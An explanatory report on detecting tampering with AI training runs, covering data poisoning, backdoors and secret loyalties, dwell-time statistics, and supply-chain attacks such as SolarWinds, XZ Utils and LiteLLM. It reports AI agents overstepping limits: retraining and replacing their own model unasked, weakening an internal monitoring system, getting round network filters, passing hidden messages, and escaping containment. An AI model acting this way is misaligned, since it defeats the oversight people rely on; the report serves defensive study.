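# Detecting tampering with AI training runs and development infrastructure

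## What tampering with a training run means and how detection is timed

Developers make a large AI model in a training run, in which software continuously adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to fit a body of data. A run often lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips. Tampering means an unauthorised or concealed change to anything that determines what the run produces, including the data, code, settings, third-party software and saved weights. Such a change can go unnoticed for a long time, partly because a trained model has no readable source code to inspect.

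The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tampering as interference with a system's development that alters its behaviour once deployed, and adds that nobody has established that it is feasible in practice. Some researchers fear that tampering could give a small group covert influence over very capable models, while others expect security measures to be enough to prevent this.

### From raw data to released model

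*No Second Run* (2026), an unusually detailed account of a recent training run, illustrates how much there is to alter. SII and Xinxu AI trained a language model with 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have, on 11.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in three months. To prepare the data, the developers put code, documents and web pages through six pipelines comprising over 30 steps, and ended up with 1,053 separate subsets. Their training software went through more than 130 versions and had 106 fields of hyperparameters, the settings that govern how training proceeds.

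Data collection is the only stage that an outsider can reach without breaking into anything, since anyone who publishes a web page or a code repository may be writing training data. A data vendor can also pass on corrupted material, knowingly or not. At the next stage, filtering, an attacker doesn't need to alter the data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that someone with access to the filters could replace a good one with a worse one that lets poisoned data through.

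The people who can change code and configuration are mostly insiders, or intruders using an insider's credentials, and changing a single number may be enough to tamper with a run. Such access is ordinary. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits five people with the pretraining software, nine with the data curation infrastructure and four with running the training, which included emergency debugging and bug fixes. Engineers routinely patch the software around a live run, so a hostile patch would not look suspicious just because it changed the code mid-run.

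The developers' own code depends on packages that other people wrote. Engineers bundle these into a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. An attacker who compromises a package's supplier, or the build system that assembles the image, gets code onto the cluster without logging in. The security foundation OWASP warns in *Development-time threats* that outside components used to train models could reach other assets in the same environment and poison the training data. The job scheduler assigns chips to the run and launches it with a given image and configuration. An administrator, an intruder with an administrator's credentials, or an AI agent that launches jobs could start the run with a different image or configuration from the one colleagues reviewed.

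During the run, the software regularly saves checkpoints. Each one contains a copy of the weights and usually the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to continue (the optimizer state). Anyone who can write to the storage that holds the checkpoints can replace one, and the run will load the replacement when it next restarts from that checkpoint.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on smaller, curated datasets and reward it for wanted behaviour. Suppliers matter here too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to execute an attacker's code.

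Evaluation follows training. Tampering with the tests or the grader doesn't change the model, but it removes a chance to catch earlier tampering. At release, someone with access to the serving machines could replace the approved weights with others. AI models already take part in much of this work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists synthetic training data, reinforcement learning environments, evaluations and training code among the things that a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt, with effects that could compound over time.

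### Sabotage, subversion and the main route

Information security aims to protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (systems keep running) and integrity (nobody alters the system or its data without permission). Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies have a commercial incentive to maintain availability, because outages immediately cost them money, and that confidentiality has at least a published framework for protecting weights against theft, while integrity has no such framework. Detection also differs, because a thief has to send stolen weights out over a network, while an attacker can change a dataset without sending anything out.

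They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. The mildest subversion in their account is a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking about politics often enough. A backdoor is harder to find because the trained-in behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A secret loyalty would be the hardest to find, because the model pursues somebody's interests across many situations with no trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) starts from this last case, in which an attacker poisons data to create loyal AI systems and then uses them to seize power.

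Sabotage is probably harder to detect than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. They consider it relatively easy because benchmarks should reveal the lost performance. But in an earlier solo essay, Banerjee allows that an attack might hurt real work without hurting benchmark scores, and that a visible drop may still be hard to trace to its source. He is also unsure how much ordinary backdoors matter. A backdoor that fires in every American codebase would do great damage, but testers would quite plausibly find it before release, while one triggered by a single obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the phrase.

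Banerjee and Aarne think the main way to achieve either goal is to poison the training data. Poisoning the public data used in pretraining requires no access to the company, but the attacker cannot know whether the material will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly. Experiments with small amounts of poisoned data support the concern, but the evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Their example is a security researcher who, they write, backdoored the model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public repositories. In his essay, Banerjee instead cites the same researcher's accidental effect on another model, Grok 4, and says he knows of no evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned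 repositories.

Direct edits to the weights rank lower because crude ones are easy to notice. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, jump above the values logged with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee cautions that these signs only help if developers check for them, and he would not be surprised if hurried developers didn't. Both examples are also about as crude as an edit can be. The authors make an exception for a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes its weights, and they recommend signed fingerprints of the weights for this case. They don't cover bugs planted in the training infrastructure, though they think such bugs are quite plausible.

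### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders. Among insiders, they worry most about executives, who can override controls, and junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less attention. Terrorist groups might try, probably with crude poisoning of public data. Ordinary criminals would earn more from ransomware or stolen weights than from tampering. Others share the concern about states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts and leaders to rank the field's needs, places a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance.

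Insider spying is no longer a hypothetical risk for AI companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* recounts that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. People familiar with the company also told reporters that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The charge does not involve tampering, and being able to see a project's details does not mean being able to change them. Still, the case shows that a frontier company may have to work out what a trusted engineer could have changed.

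AI agents fit the older categories badly. Banerjee and Aarne discuss attacks by misaligned agents with their own goals, but thought the models of the time probably could not carry them out. An agent may not need a hidden goal, however. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model behind both the application and future copies of itself, although nobody had told it to train anything. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The useful category for detection is therefore any agent with write access, whatever its motives.

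### Six moments that "detection" runs together

Security firms usually report dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first access and the intrusion's detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025. Dwell time is too coarse a measure for a training run, where at least six moments matter: first access, the first altered artefact, the first recorded signal, the first time someone takes that signal seriously, attribution, and the point when the full extent of the changes is known.

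First access is a poor starting point for timing the detection of some kinds of tampering. An insider has had lawful access since being hired, and someone who poisons a public web page never enters the company. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case that combines intrusion with public poisoning: spies break into an AI company to study its data filters, then plant the poison in public repositories that the company will later collect, so the first altered artefact is outside the company.

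The date of that first alteration matters most for repair, because everything the run produces once it reaches the poisoned material is suspect. That date may not coincide with any recorded signal. In one of the pilot runs in *No Second Run*, two layers of the model developed severe imbalances in how they shared work among their sub-networks, but the average across all layers stayed in its usual range, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the problem.

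Signals of tampering also have to survive until someone checks them. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a small Tamil language model. Checkpoints were copied off the training machine about every two hours, but for much of the run the step-by-step metrics and logs existed only on that machine. An intruder who controlled the machine could have deleted those metrics and logs.

Staff have to judge whether a signal is cause for concern. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, US government guidance by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), separates an event (anything observable), an adverse event (one with a negative consequence) and an incident, which staff declare only after analysis, since an anomaly may be innocent. Detection can be quick without ending the exposure. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got round network filters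 during training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

Detection can also be slow. OpenAI models had been leaving one another messages since May 2026 before they broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither episode involved outsiders altering a training run, but the same delay between recording evidence and acting on it would apply if one did.

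Attribution involves finding which change caused the symptom, then finding who made the change and whether they meant to cause harm. The best public figure for how long the first step takes comes from accidental faults. *No Second Run* reports that its team resolved five of them in about a month, with AI agents searching the records, and says that such problems can otherwise take months. In one, the software changed the order of the training data when a run resumed with a different parallel setup. In another, the pilot models generated advertisements, which the team traced to advertisements and low-quality web pages left in the training data.

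Tampering would probably take longer to detect than these faults, because nobody was hiding them or falsifying the records, and the advertisements appeared without the secret trigger that a backdoor would need. A saboteur could also introduce the data-order fault on purpose, and a reviewer could not tell from the code alone whether it was malicious or a mistake.

Scoping comes last, and Nelson and colleagues rate estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of a response. Superficial scoping lets the incident continue on other machines. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI staff discovered that AI agents had escaped and cleaned up the compromised system, but the agents broke out again two days later without being detected. When a model has been tampered with, investigators have to check every later checkpoint and any other model trained on its output.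 Kutscher notes that if an intrusion lasts longer than the logs are kept, investigators may never learn how it began or how far it went.

### The run's own deadlines

In a training run, the consequences of discovering tampering late also worsen sharply at certain dates. While training continues, engineers can return to the last checkpoint from before the alteration and resume there. If somebody corrupts the code one month into a three-month run, the team has to repeat two weeks of computing if it finds the change two weeks later, or two months if it finds it on the last day. Both figures assume that the team knows when the alteration happened and still has a clean checkpoint from before it. If the data was poisoned from the first day, no clean checkpoint exists and the team has to start again.

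According to *No Second Run*, a full run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects can afford only one at full length. Its developers spent a month on diagnosis, a third of their whole schedule. An investigation of that length, begun in the final weeks of training, would end after the training did.

The next deadline for detection is internal deployment, because companies use new models themselves before releasing them. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available to its staff for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, a subverted model could write code and produce training data for its successor, which would widen the scope of any later investigation.

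If tampering is discovered after release, the developer needs to recall the model as well as retrain it. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, researchers discover the backdoor in the coding agent nine months after release. The company can withdraw the agent, but its customers can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code and have to rewrite years of software. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

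## What published detection times measure

The 14-day median dwell time for 2025 comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that companies hire to investigate break-ins. The median was 11 days in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to spies and to North Koreans who use false identities to get jobs as remote IT workers, both of whom want to stay. The median dwell time was 122 days for each group's cases.

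Banerjee and Aarne consider states and insiders the most likely attackers on a model's integrity, so 122 days is a more relevant figure for a training run than 14. It still applies only loosely, because catching a fake IT worker means discovering a false identity, which an engineer working under a real name doesn't have. Even with that clue available, several of the fake workers went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

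Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of the 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders such as law enforcement alerted the victim in 34%, and the attackers made themselves known in the other 14%. Help Net Security reports a median dwell time of about nine days for intrusions that victims detected themselves and 25 days for those that outsiders reported. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives similar medians for 2024, of 10 and 26 days, and a median of five days when the attackers contacted the victim, notably in ransomware cases.

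So nearly half of these victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else. Companies could rely much less on outsiders to tell them about tampering. An extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, but a saboteur gains nothing by making contact. Police may recognise an intruder's servers or come across stolen files, but they can't see that someone has edited a private dataset.

### Fifteen years of medians

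Mandiant's median detection time was 416 days in 2011. *M-Trends 2018* (Mandiant, 2018) reports medians of 205 days for 2014, 99 for 2016 and 101 for 2017. The median dropped below a month in 2020 and reached its low of 10 days in 2023. Kutscher (2022), in *M-Trends 2022*, took the 2021 figure of 21 days as evidence that organisations were detecting attacks faster.

Defenders were probably getting better at detecting intrusions, but attackers had also changed what they did. When the median dwell time fell to 78 days in 2018, Intelligent CIO Europe mentioned a rise in ransom demands and other attacks that victims notice immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* made a similar point about the fall from 56 days to 24 in 2020, and Mandiant itself listed ransomware among the causes of the 2023 low.

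A change in the mix of attacks can shift the median dramatically. Suppose investigators handle ten intrusions that lasted 200 days and eight that lasted 5 days. The median is 200 days. Four more 5-day cases would lower it to 5 days, even though the quiet intruders stay as long as before.

Looking only at intrusions that victims detected themselves doesn't remove this problem, because victims detect some ransomware themselves too. In 2025, they identified 41% of ransomware cases, and the attackers announced another 44%. The drop in the median detection time for self-detected intrusions, from 57.5 days in 2017 to about nine in 2025, therefore isn't clear evidence of progress by defenders.

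Better detection can raise the median detection time. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median rose from 106 days in 2016 to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the rise to national police forces, which had started notifying more victims and had uncovered old intrusions as a result. The latest global rise also has more to do with a change in the mix of attackers than with the quality of defence. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

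### Why IBM's figure is so much longer

The other widely cited series comes from IBM, which sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that these organisations took an average of 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it. The IBM figures for earlier years in the table below come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Mandiant's figures are dated roughly by year of investigation and IBM's by year of publication.

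| Year | Mandiant: median dwell time (days) | IBM: mean time to identify a breach (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 101 | 191 |
| 2018 | 78 | 197 |
| 2019 | 56 | 206 |
| 2020 | 24 | 207 |
| 2021 | 21 | 212 |
| 2022 | 16 | 207 |
| 2023 | 10 | 204 |
| 2024 | 11 | 194 |
| 2025 | 14 | 181 |
| 2026 | none yet | 183 |

Mandiant's median detection time has fallen by 86% since 2017, while IBM's mean has hardly changed. This is partly because a few very long delays can pull up a mean. A median is the middle case, so it stays the same whether the longest intrusion lasted one year or five. Mandiant uses the median to limit the influence of outliers, but in quiet tampering the outliers are the cases of interest.

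Arithmetic alone could explain a thirteenfold gap only if some intrusions lasted extremely long. Some do, as Mandiant's 2017 cases ranged from less than a week to more than 2,000 days. Companies may well now catch noisy intruders within days and quiet ones no sooner than before, but these two series can't establish that because they don't cover the same kind of incident.

IBM defines a breach as an event that potentially puts personal records or confidential data at risk, and its sample excludes very small and very large breaches. Altering a training dataset without exposing any of it would not count as a breach. The sample also includes accidents. In the 2025 edition, human error caused 26% of the breaches and IT failures caused 23%. Companies identified insider errors in 162 days and system errors in 167, both faster than the overall mean of 181, so accidents don't explain the long average.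 Breaches caused by malicious insiders and compromised suppliers, the causes closest to tampering, took 194 and 196 days to identify.

The times for all nine causes in the 2025 edition are oddly close together, ranging from 162 to 196 days. Breaches that began with a denial-of-service attack, which visibly disrupts a service, supposedly took 178 days to identify. When the attacker disclosed the breach, the average was 183 days, compared with Mandiant's median of five days for attackers who made contact in 2024. The method may explain these figures. Ponemon's researchers interview staff after the event, whereas Mandiant's investigators look for traces of the intruder. Some interviewees may be dating something later than the first sign of trouble, such as the day the company worked out whose records had leaked, though this is a guess.

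IBM acknowledges that the researchers chose organisations by judgement, so margins of error don't apply, and that they believe the sample is skewed towards companies with mature privacy or security programmes. It also acknowledges that they didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part were different. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM sells the kinds of security product its findings favour, and that each edition studies a new set of organisations. A change from 181 to 183 days is therefore not evidence that detection has slowed.

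### What the samples leave out

Both series count only intrusions that somebody detected, so they leave out those that ended unnoticed and those still under way that nobody has found yet. If quiet intrusions are becoming more common, some of the increase will not appear in the published figures for years.

Mandiant's clients also select themselves. The company acknowledged in 2018 that a firm that has missed an intrusion is probably less confident of investigating it alone, so the sample would tend to overrepresent victims who first heard of the intrusion from outsiders. This self-selection lengthens the measured dwell time, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour and cleans up by itself has no reason to call Mandiant. Sophos (2025), a security firm, compared customers whose systems it monitors with customers that call it in to respond to an incident. It attributed the differences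 it found to active monitoring, but companies that pay for monitoring may well differ in other ways too.

The start dates are uncertain as well. Mandiant measures from the first evidence of compromise, which can be later than the compromise itself. Some intruders clear system logs and disguise changes to files. Others stay longer than organizations keep logs. Kutscher cites intrusions of nearly 400 days, while logs usually cover only 90. If the oldest surviving trace is 60 days old, an intrusion that started a year ago may count as a 60-day intrusion in the statistics.

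Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The missing cases and late start dates both make the published figure too short as an estimate of how long a careful attacker would go undetected. The bias in Mandiant's client list makes the figure too long, but mainly by leaving out companies that caught ordinary intruders quickly.

### An illustration with 100 intrusions

How long a typical intrusion lasts is a separate question from what kind of intruder is inside a network today. Suppose that every year 90 loud intrusions last 5 days each and 10 quiet ones last 200 days each. The median duration is 5 days, since the middle cases are all loud. The mean is (90 × 5 + 10 × 200) / 100, or 24.5 days.

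The loud intrusions add up to 450 days with an intruder present and the quiet ones to 2,000, so quiet intrusions account for about 82% of intrusion-days. If intrusions start evenly through the year, about 6.7 are under way on an average day, and 5.5 of those are quiet. The longer an intrusion lasts, the more likely it is to be under way at a randomly chosen moment, which statisticians call length bias. An intrusion picked at random from those under way will last 164 days on average from start to finish, nearly seven times the mean across all intrusions.

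A developer about to start a training run needs the answer to the second question. Any intruder already inside its network is probably a quiet one, even though nine out of ten intrusions are loud.

Defenders who miss more of the quiet intrusions can report a shorter mean detection time, because the data include only detected cases. In the same example, if defenders never detect half of the quiet intrusions, 95 cases remain in the data. The mean falls from 24.5 days to about 15, and the median stays at 5.

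### An illustration with a 90-day run

No published series of detection times covers training runs, so any estimate for them has to be based on figures for ordinary intrusions. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but the most common causes were compromised connected software and misconfigured cloud services, which could affect any company using AI.

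Take a 90-day run in which someone tampers on day one, and assume that detection delays are exponential. This means that the chance of detection is the same every day, however long the tampering has already lasted. If the median delay is *m* days, then half of the remaining cases come to light in every period of *m* days, and the chance of detection within *t* days is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

If the median detection time is 14 days, the run lasts more than six times the median, and the chance of detection before it ends is about 99%. The chance falls to about 40% if the median is 122 days, which is longer than the run.

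Most tampering would not start on day one, and a later start leaves less time to notice it. If the tampering is equally likely to begin at any point in the run, the chance of detection before the end is the average of the formula over every possible amount of remaining time. For a run of *T* days, that average is

1 − (1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*)) / ((*T*/*m*) × ln 2).

For the 90-day run, this gives about 78% with a 14-day median and about 22% with a 122-day median. The result therefore depends far more on which intruders are used for comparison than on any year-to-year change in Mandiant's global figure.

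Dwell time also starts before the tampering, though perhaps not by much. Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients by agreement to test their defences, needed five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, according to its report on 2023. An intruder who worked at that speed and was present for 14 days would have about a week left to tamper.

The exponential assumption is itself doubtful. If dwell times were exponential with a median of 101 days, about one intrusion in a million would last more than 2,000 days. Yet Mandiant's 2017 data, which have that median, include a case of 2,085 days in the Asia-Pacific region. This is probably because the data mix very different populations, with medians of 75.5 days in the Americas and 498 in Asia-Pacific. In such a mixture, the easily detected intrusions tend to be found first, so the daily chance of detecting one of the remaining intrusions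 falls over time. After a month without an alarm, any tampering still in the run is more likely to be well hidden, and the odds of finding it are worse than a formula based on the overall median would give.

The chance of detection would probably also rise in jumps. If nobody examines the data or the weights closely until the evaluations after training, the chance of finding a subtle change stays close to zero for 90 days and then rises sharply. Tampering on day one gives the defenders the most time to find it, but it also helps the attacker because it leaves no clean part of the run to compare with.

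Finally, the formula implies that somebody eventually detects every change. The 122-day median cannot support this, because it covers only intrusions that were discovered. If a quarter of all changes left no evidence that anyone would ever examine, the 40% chance of detecting tampering from day one would fall to 30%, and it could not exceed 75% however long the run lasted.

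## How long compromised software build systems went unnoticed

The closest precedents for tampering with a training run are attacks on producers of ordinary software, in which someone changed the code after developers wrote it and before users ran it. In the best-documented cases, investigators dated the break-in, the first alteration and the discovery separately.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020, Orion updates carried hidden code, called SUNBURST, that gave intruders access to customers' systems. Security engineers also call this a backdoor, although it is a way into a computer rather than a behaviour trained into a model.

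SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, starts its timeline in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the exact day as 4 September. The company learned of the attack 465 days later, on 12 December 2020. In May 2021, SolarWinds reported traces of the intruders from at least nine months before October 2019, so they had been inside since January 2019 or earlier. It still didn't know exactly when or how they got in. According to an interim SolarWinds update, the intruders had varied or disabled audit logs and timestamps, which probably made this harder to determine.

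The first altered SolarWinds release came out in October 2019 and contained only test code, apparently to see whether the method worked. The intruders put the real backdoor into releases from 20 February 2020. They removed it from SolarWinds' systems that June, so the tampering had ended about six months before anyone at the company heard of it.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the developers missed the change. The intruders had installed on the build server a program that checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, the program replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and restored the original. It compared hashes (short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes) before the swap, because a mismatched file could have broken the build and led developers to inspect the machine. The inserted code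 also suppressed compiler warnings that might have revealed it.

The source repository therefore stayed clean, and a line-by-line review would have found nothing. SolarWinds then signed the altered product. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed exactly these bytes, and FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) identified SolarWinds' signature, dated 24 March 2020, on the infected component. Customers who checked the signature would have confirmed that the file came from SolarWinds, but not discovered that it had been altered before signing.

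FireEye, a security company that used Orion and owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the backdoor indirectly, after an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, noted that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the alert was initially rated "severity zero". Staff asked the employee about it anyway, and he had not registered the phone.

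More than 100 people then worked on the investigation, and they turned to Orion only after exhausting almost every other lead. The Record reports that they examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines of code before isolating the implant. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* recounts that the intruders had by then had access to FireEye's network for several months, often entering for a few hours at a time with a week between visits.

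Others had come close to discovering the compromise much earlier. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) relays a Wired report that the US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion in late May 2020. The department pointed SolarWinds to a specific file, according to another Wired extract in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. The company's engineers could find no vulnerability in their code, perhaps because they were looking at the clean version in the repository, and the correspondence stopped after some weeks.

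SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that may also have been related to the compromise. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security firms without finding the cause. More than six months passed before anyone understood the Justice Department's signal.

### Codecov

In 2021, tampering with a script from Codecov went unnoticed for 60 days. Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover, and customers' build pipelines (the automated systems that test and package code) downloaded and ran its Bash Uploader script. *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, dates the first unauthorised change to the script to 31 January and the discovery to 1 April. Codecov told customers on 15 April. The altered script had been collecting the pipelines' environment variables, where engineers often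 keep passwords and keys.

Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) reports that a customer discovered the tampering by computing the hash of the script it had downloaded and finding that it did not match the hash published on GitHub. The attacker had a key to the cloud storage that served the script, but the reference hash was stored elsewhere, so changing the script did not change the published hash.

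The same comparison could have exposed the change on the first day. Codecov concedes that it had never properly documented how to do it, which may be why nobody reported a mismatch for two months. Duo (2021) quotes Codecov's chief executive as saying that the alterations were "periodic", so if the script was clean in between, a customer who checked on the wrong day would have seen a match. Codecov apparently had no alarm on the file, but it later added one that notifies staff of any change to the script.

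### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression package that many versions of the Linux operating system include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how a contributor using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work. Jia Tan sent a first, innocuous patch on 29 October 2021 and then useful ones. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained to Collin about slow progress and urged him to share control. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

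The attack on XZ Utils began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added hidden code disguised as test files. A release containing the working backdoor followed a day later, and Andres Freund, an engineer who used the software, discovered it on 28 March. That was 34 days after the first malicious change, 15 months after Jia Tan gained write access and 29 months after Jia Tan's first patch. The two longer periods show the attacker's patience, but only the 34 days measure how well anyone detected the tampering, because reviewers had little to find before then.

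Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traces the discovery of the xz backdoor to remote logins that were using a lot of processor time on his machines, which ran a pre-release version of Debian Linux. In his test, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored package and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that catches memory mistakes. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, spent weeks on these oddities and at first suspected Debian's own package. The backdoor made the investigation harder by staying inactive under some debugging tools.

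As with Orion, the signature did not protect users. The maintainer, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the infected release files, and Jia Tan was authorized to do both. The script that activated the hidden code was in those files but not in the public repository. Comparing the two would have revealed an extra file, but packagers routinely add files of that type at release, so someone would have had to read it to see that it was suspicious.

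Other people had also seen symptoms. Red Hat's Linux distributions began to show Valgrind errors at the backdoor's entry point on 4 March. Jia Tan, who had caused the errors and was also a maintainer responsible for explaining them, responded with a supposed fix on 8 March, then changed the backdoor itself the next day to stop them. A year earlier, Jia Tan had redirected bug reports from an automated testing service to their own address. Luckily, most Linux distributions that had adopted the infected releases had put them only in pre-release versions.

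### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a software library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, as the likely origin of the attack on LiteLLM. LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. HackerNoon dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March 2026.

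On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process. They uploaded a second version 13 minutes later. The package searched each machine for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials and sent them to a server that imitated LiteLLM's own. The second version might have gone unnoticed for longer if not for a programming error. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, repeating until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch whose machine had crashed investigated the cause with an AI coding agent. The version on PyPI had no matching release on GitHub.

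The attackers again seem to have controlled the place where people would report the problem. The project owner's account closed the public discussion on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

Most reports repeat LiteLLM's statement that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report, and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked downloads. The accounts conflict, because a 40-minute exposure would have ended before the first report. PyPI is probably the better source because it imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

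Quick detection mattered because many machines install the newest version automatically. PyPI puts normal traffic at roughly 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, of which 40% to 50% did not specify a version. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, those unspecified installations would amount to between 100,000 and 130,000 downloads of malicious code. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000, possibly because it counts only one of the two versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its packages, meaning it listed the exact version of each one it needed.

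Three days later, Datadog Security Labs recorded, the same campaign hit Telnyx, a telephone-services package. This time PyPI quarantined the package automatically. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted researchers, and it blocks a package when the reports carry enough weight, before any administrator looks at it.

### The long tail of a short exposure

Passwords and keys stolen by a malicious package keep working after the package is removed, until their owner changes them, and an intruder who logs in with them looks like an employee. Credentials stolen in the Trivy compromise led to the LiteLLM uploads five days later. The effects of the Codecov compromise lasted longer. In early May 2021, a month after Codecov repaired its script, the communications company Twilio announced that the same attacker had taken some email addresses, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

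Estimates of the total exposure from the LiteLLM attack in March are much less reliable. The security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 exposed build pipelines. In ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, CloudSEK stresses that exposure is not proof of compromise. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, the company also describes its figures as reconstructed and in need of independent verification. The pipeline count is more than three times the number of downloads that PyPI's figures suggest. Copies that companies store internally could explain some of the difference, but CloudSEK may also have counted pipelines that could have fetched the package but didn't.

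LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October 2026. As in March, a brief leak had late consequences, but the attackers did not use credentials stolen then. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key for the project's platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

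An attacker used the key 136 days later, on 10 October, and gained owner access to LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That evening the attacker also used two automated jobs to steal two engineers' access tokens, then deleted the jobs' records minutes later. Nothing visible happened for the next ten days. On the morning of 21 October, the attacker redirected the release pipeline to a lookalike repository whose owner's name differed from the real one by a hyphen, and the pipeline published a malicious version at about 11:40 UTC. Docker, a service that distributes container images, also carried malicious copies (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

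A LiteLLM release normally needed an authorised engineer and approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Requiring two accounts protects against one dishonest engineer, but not against an intruder who holds both accounts.

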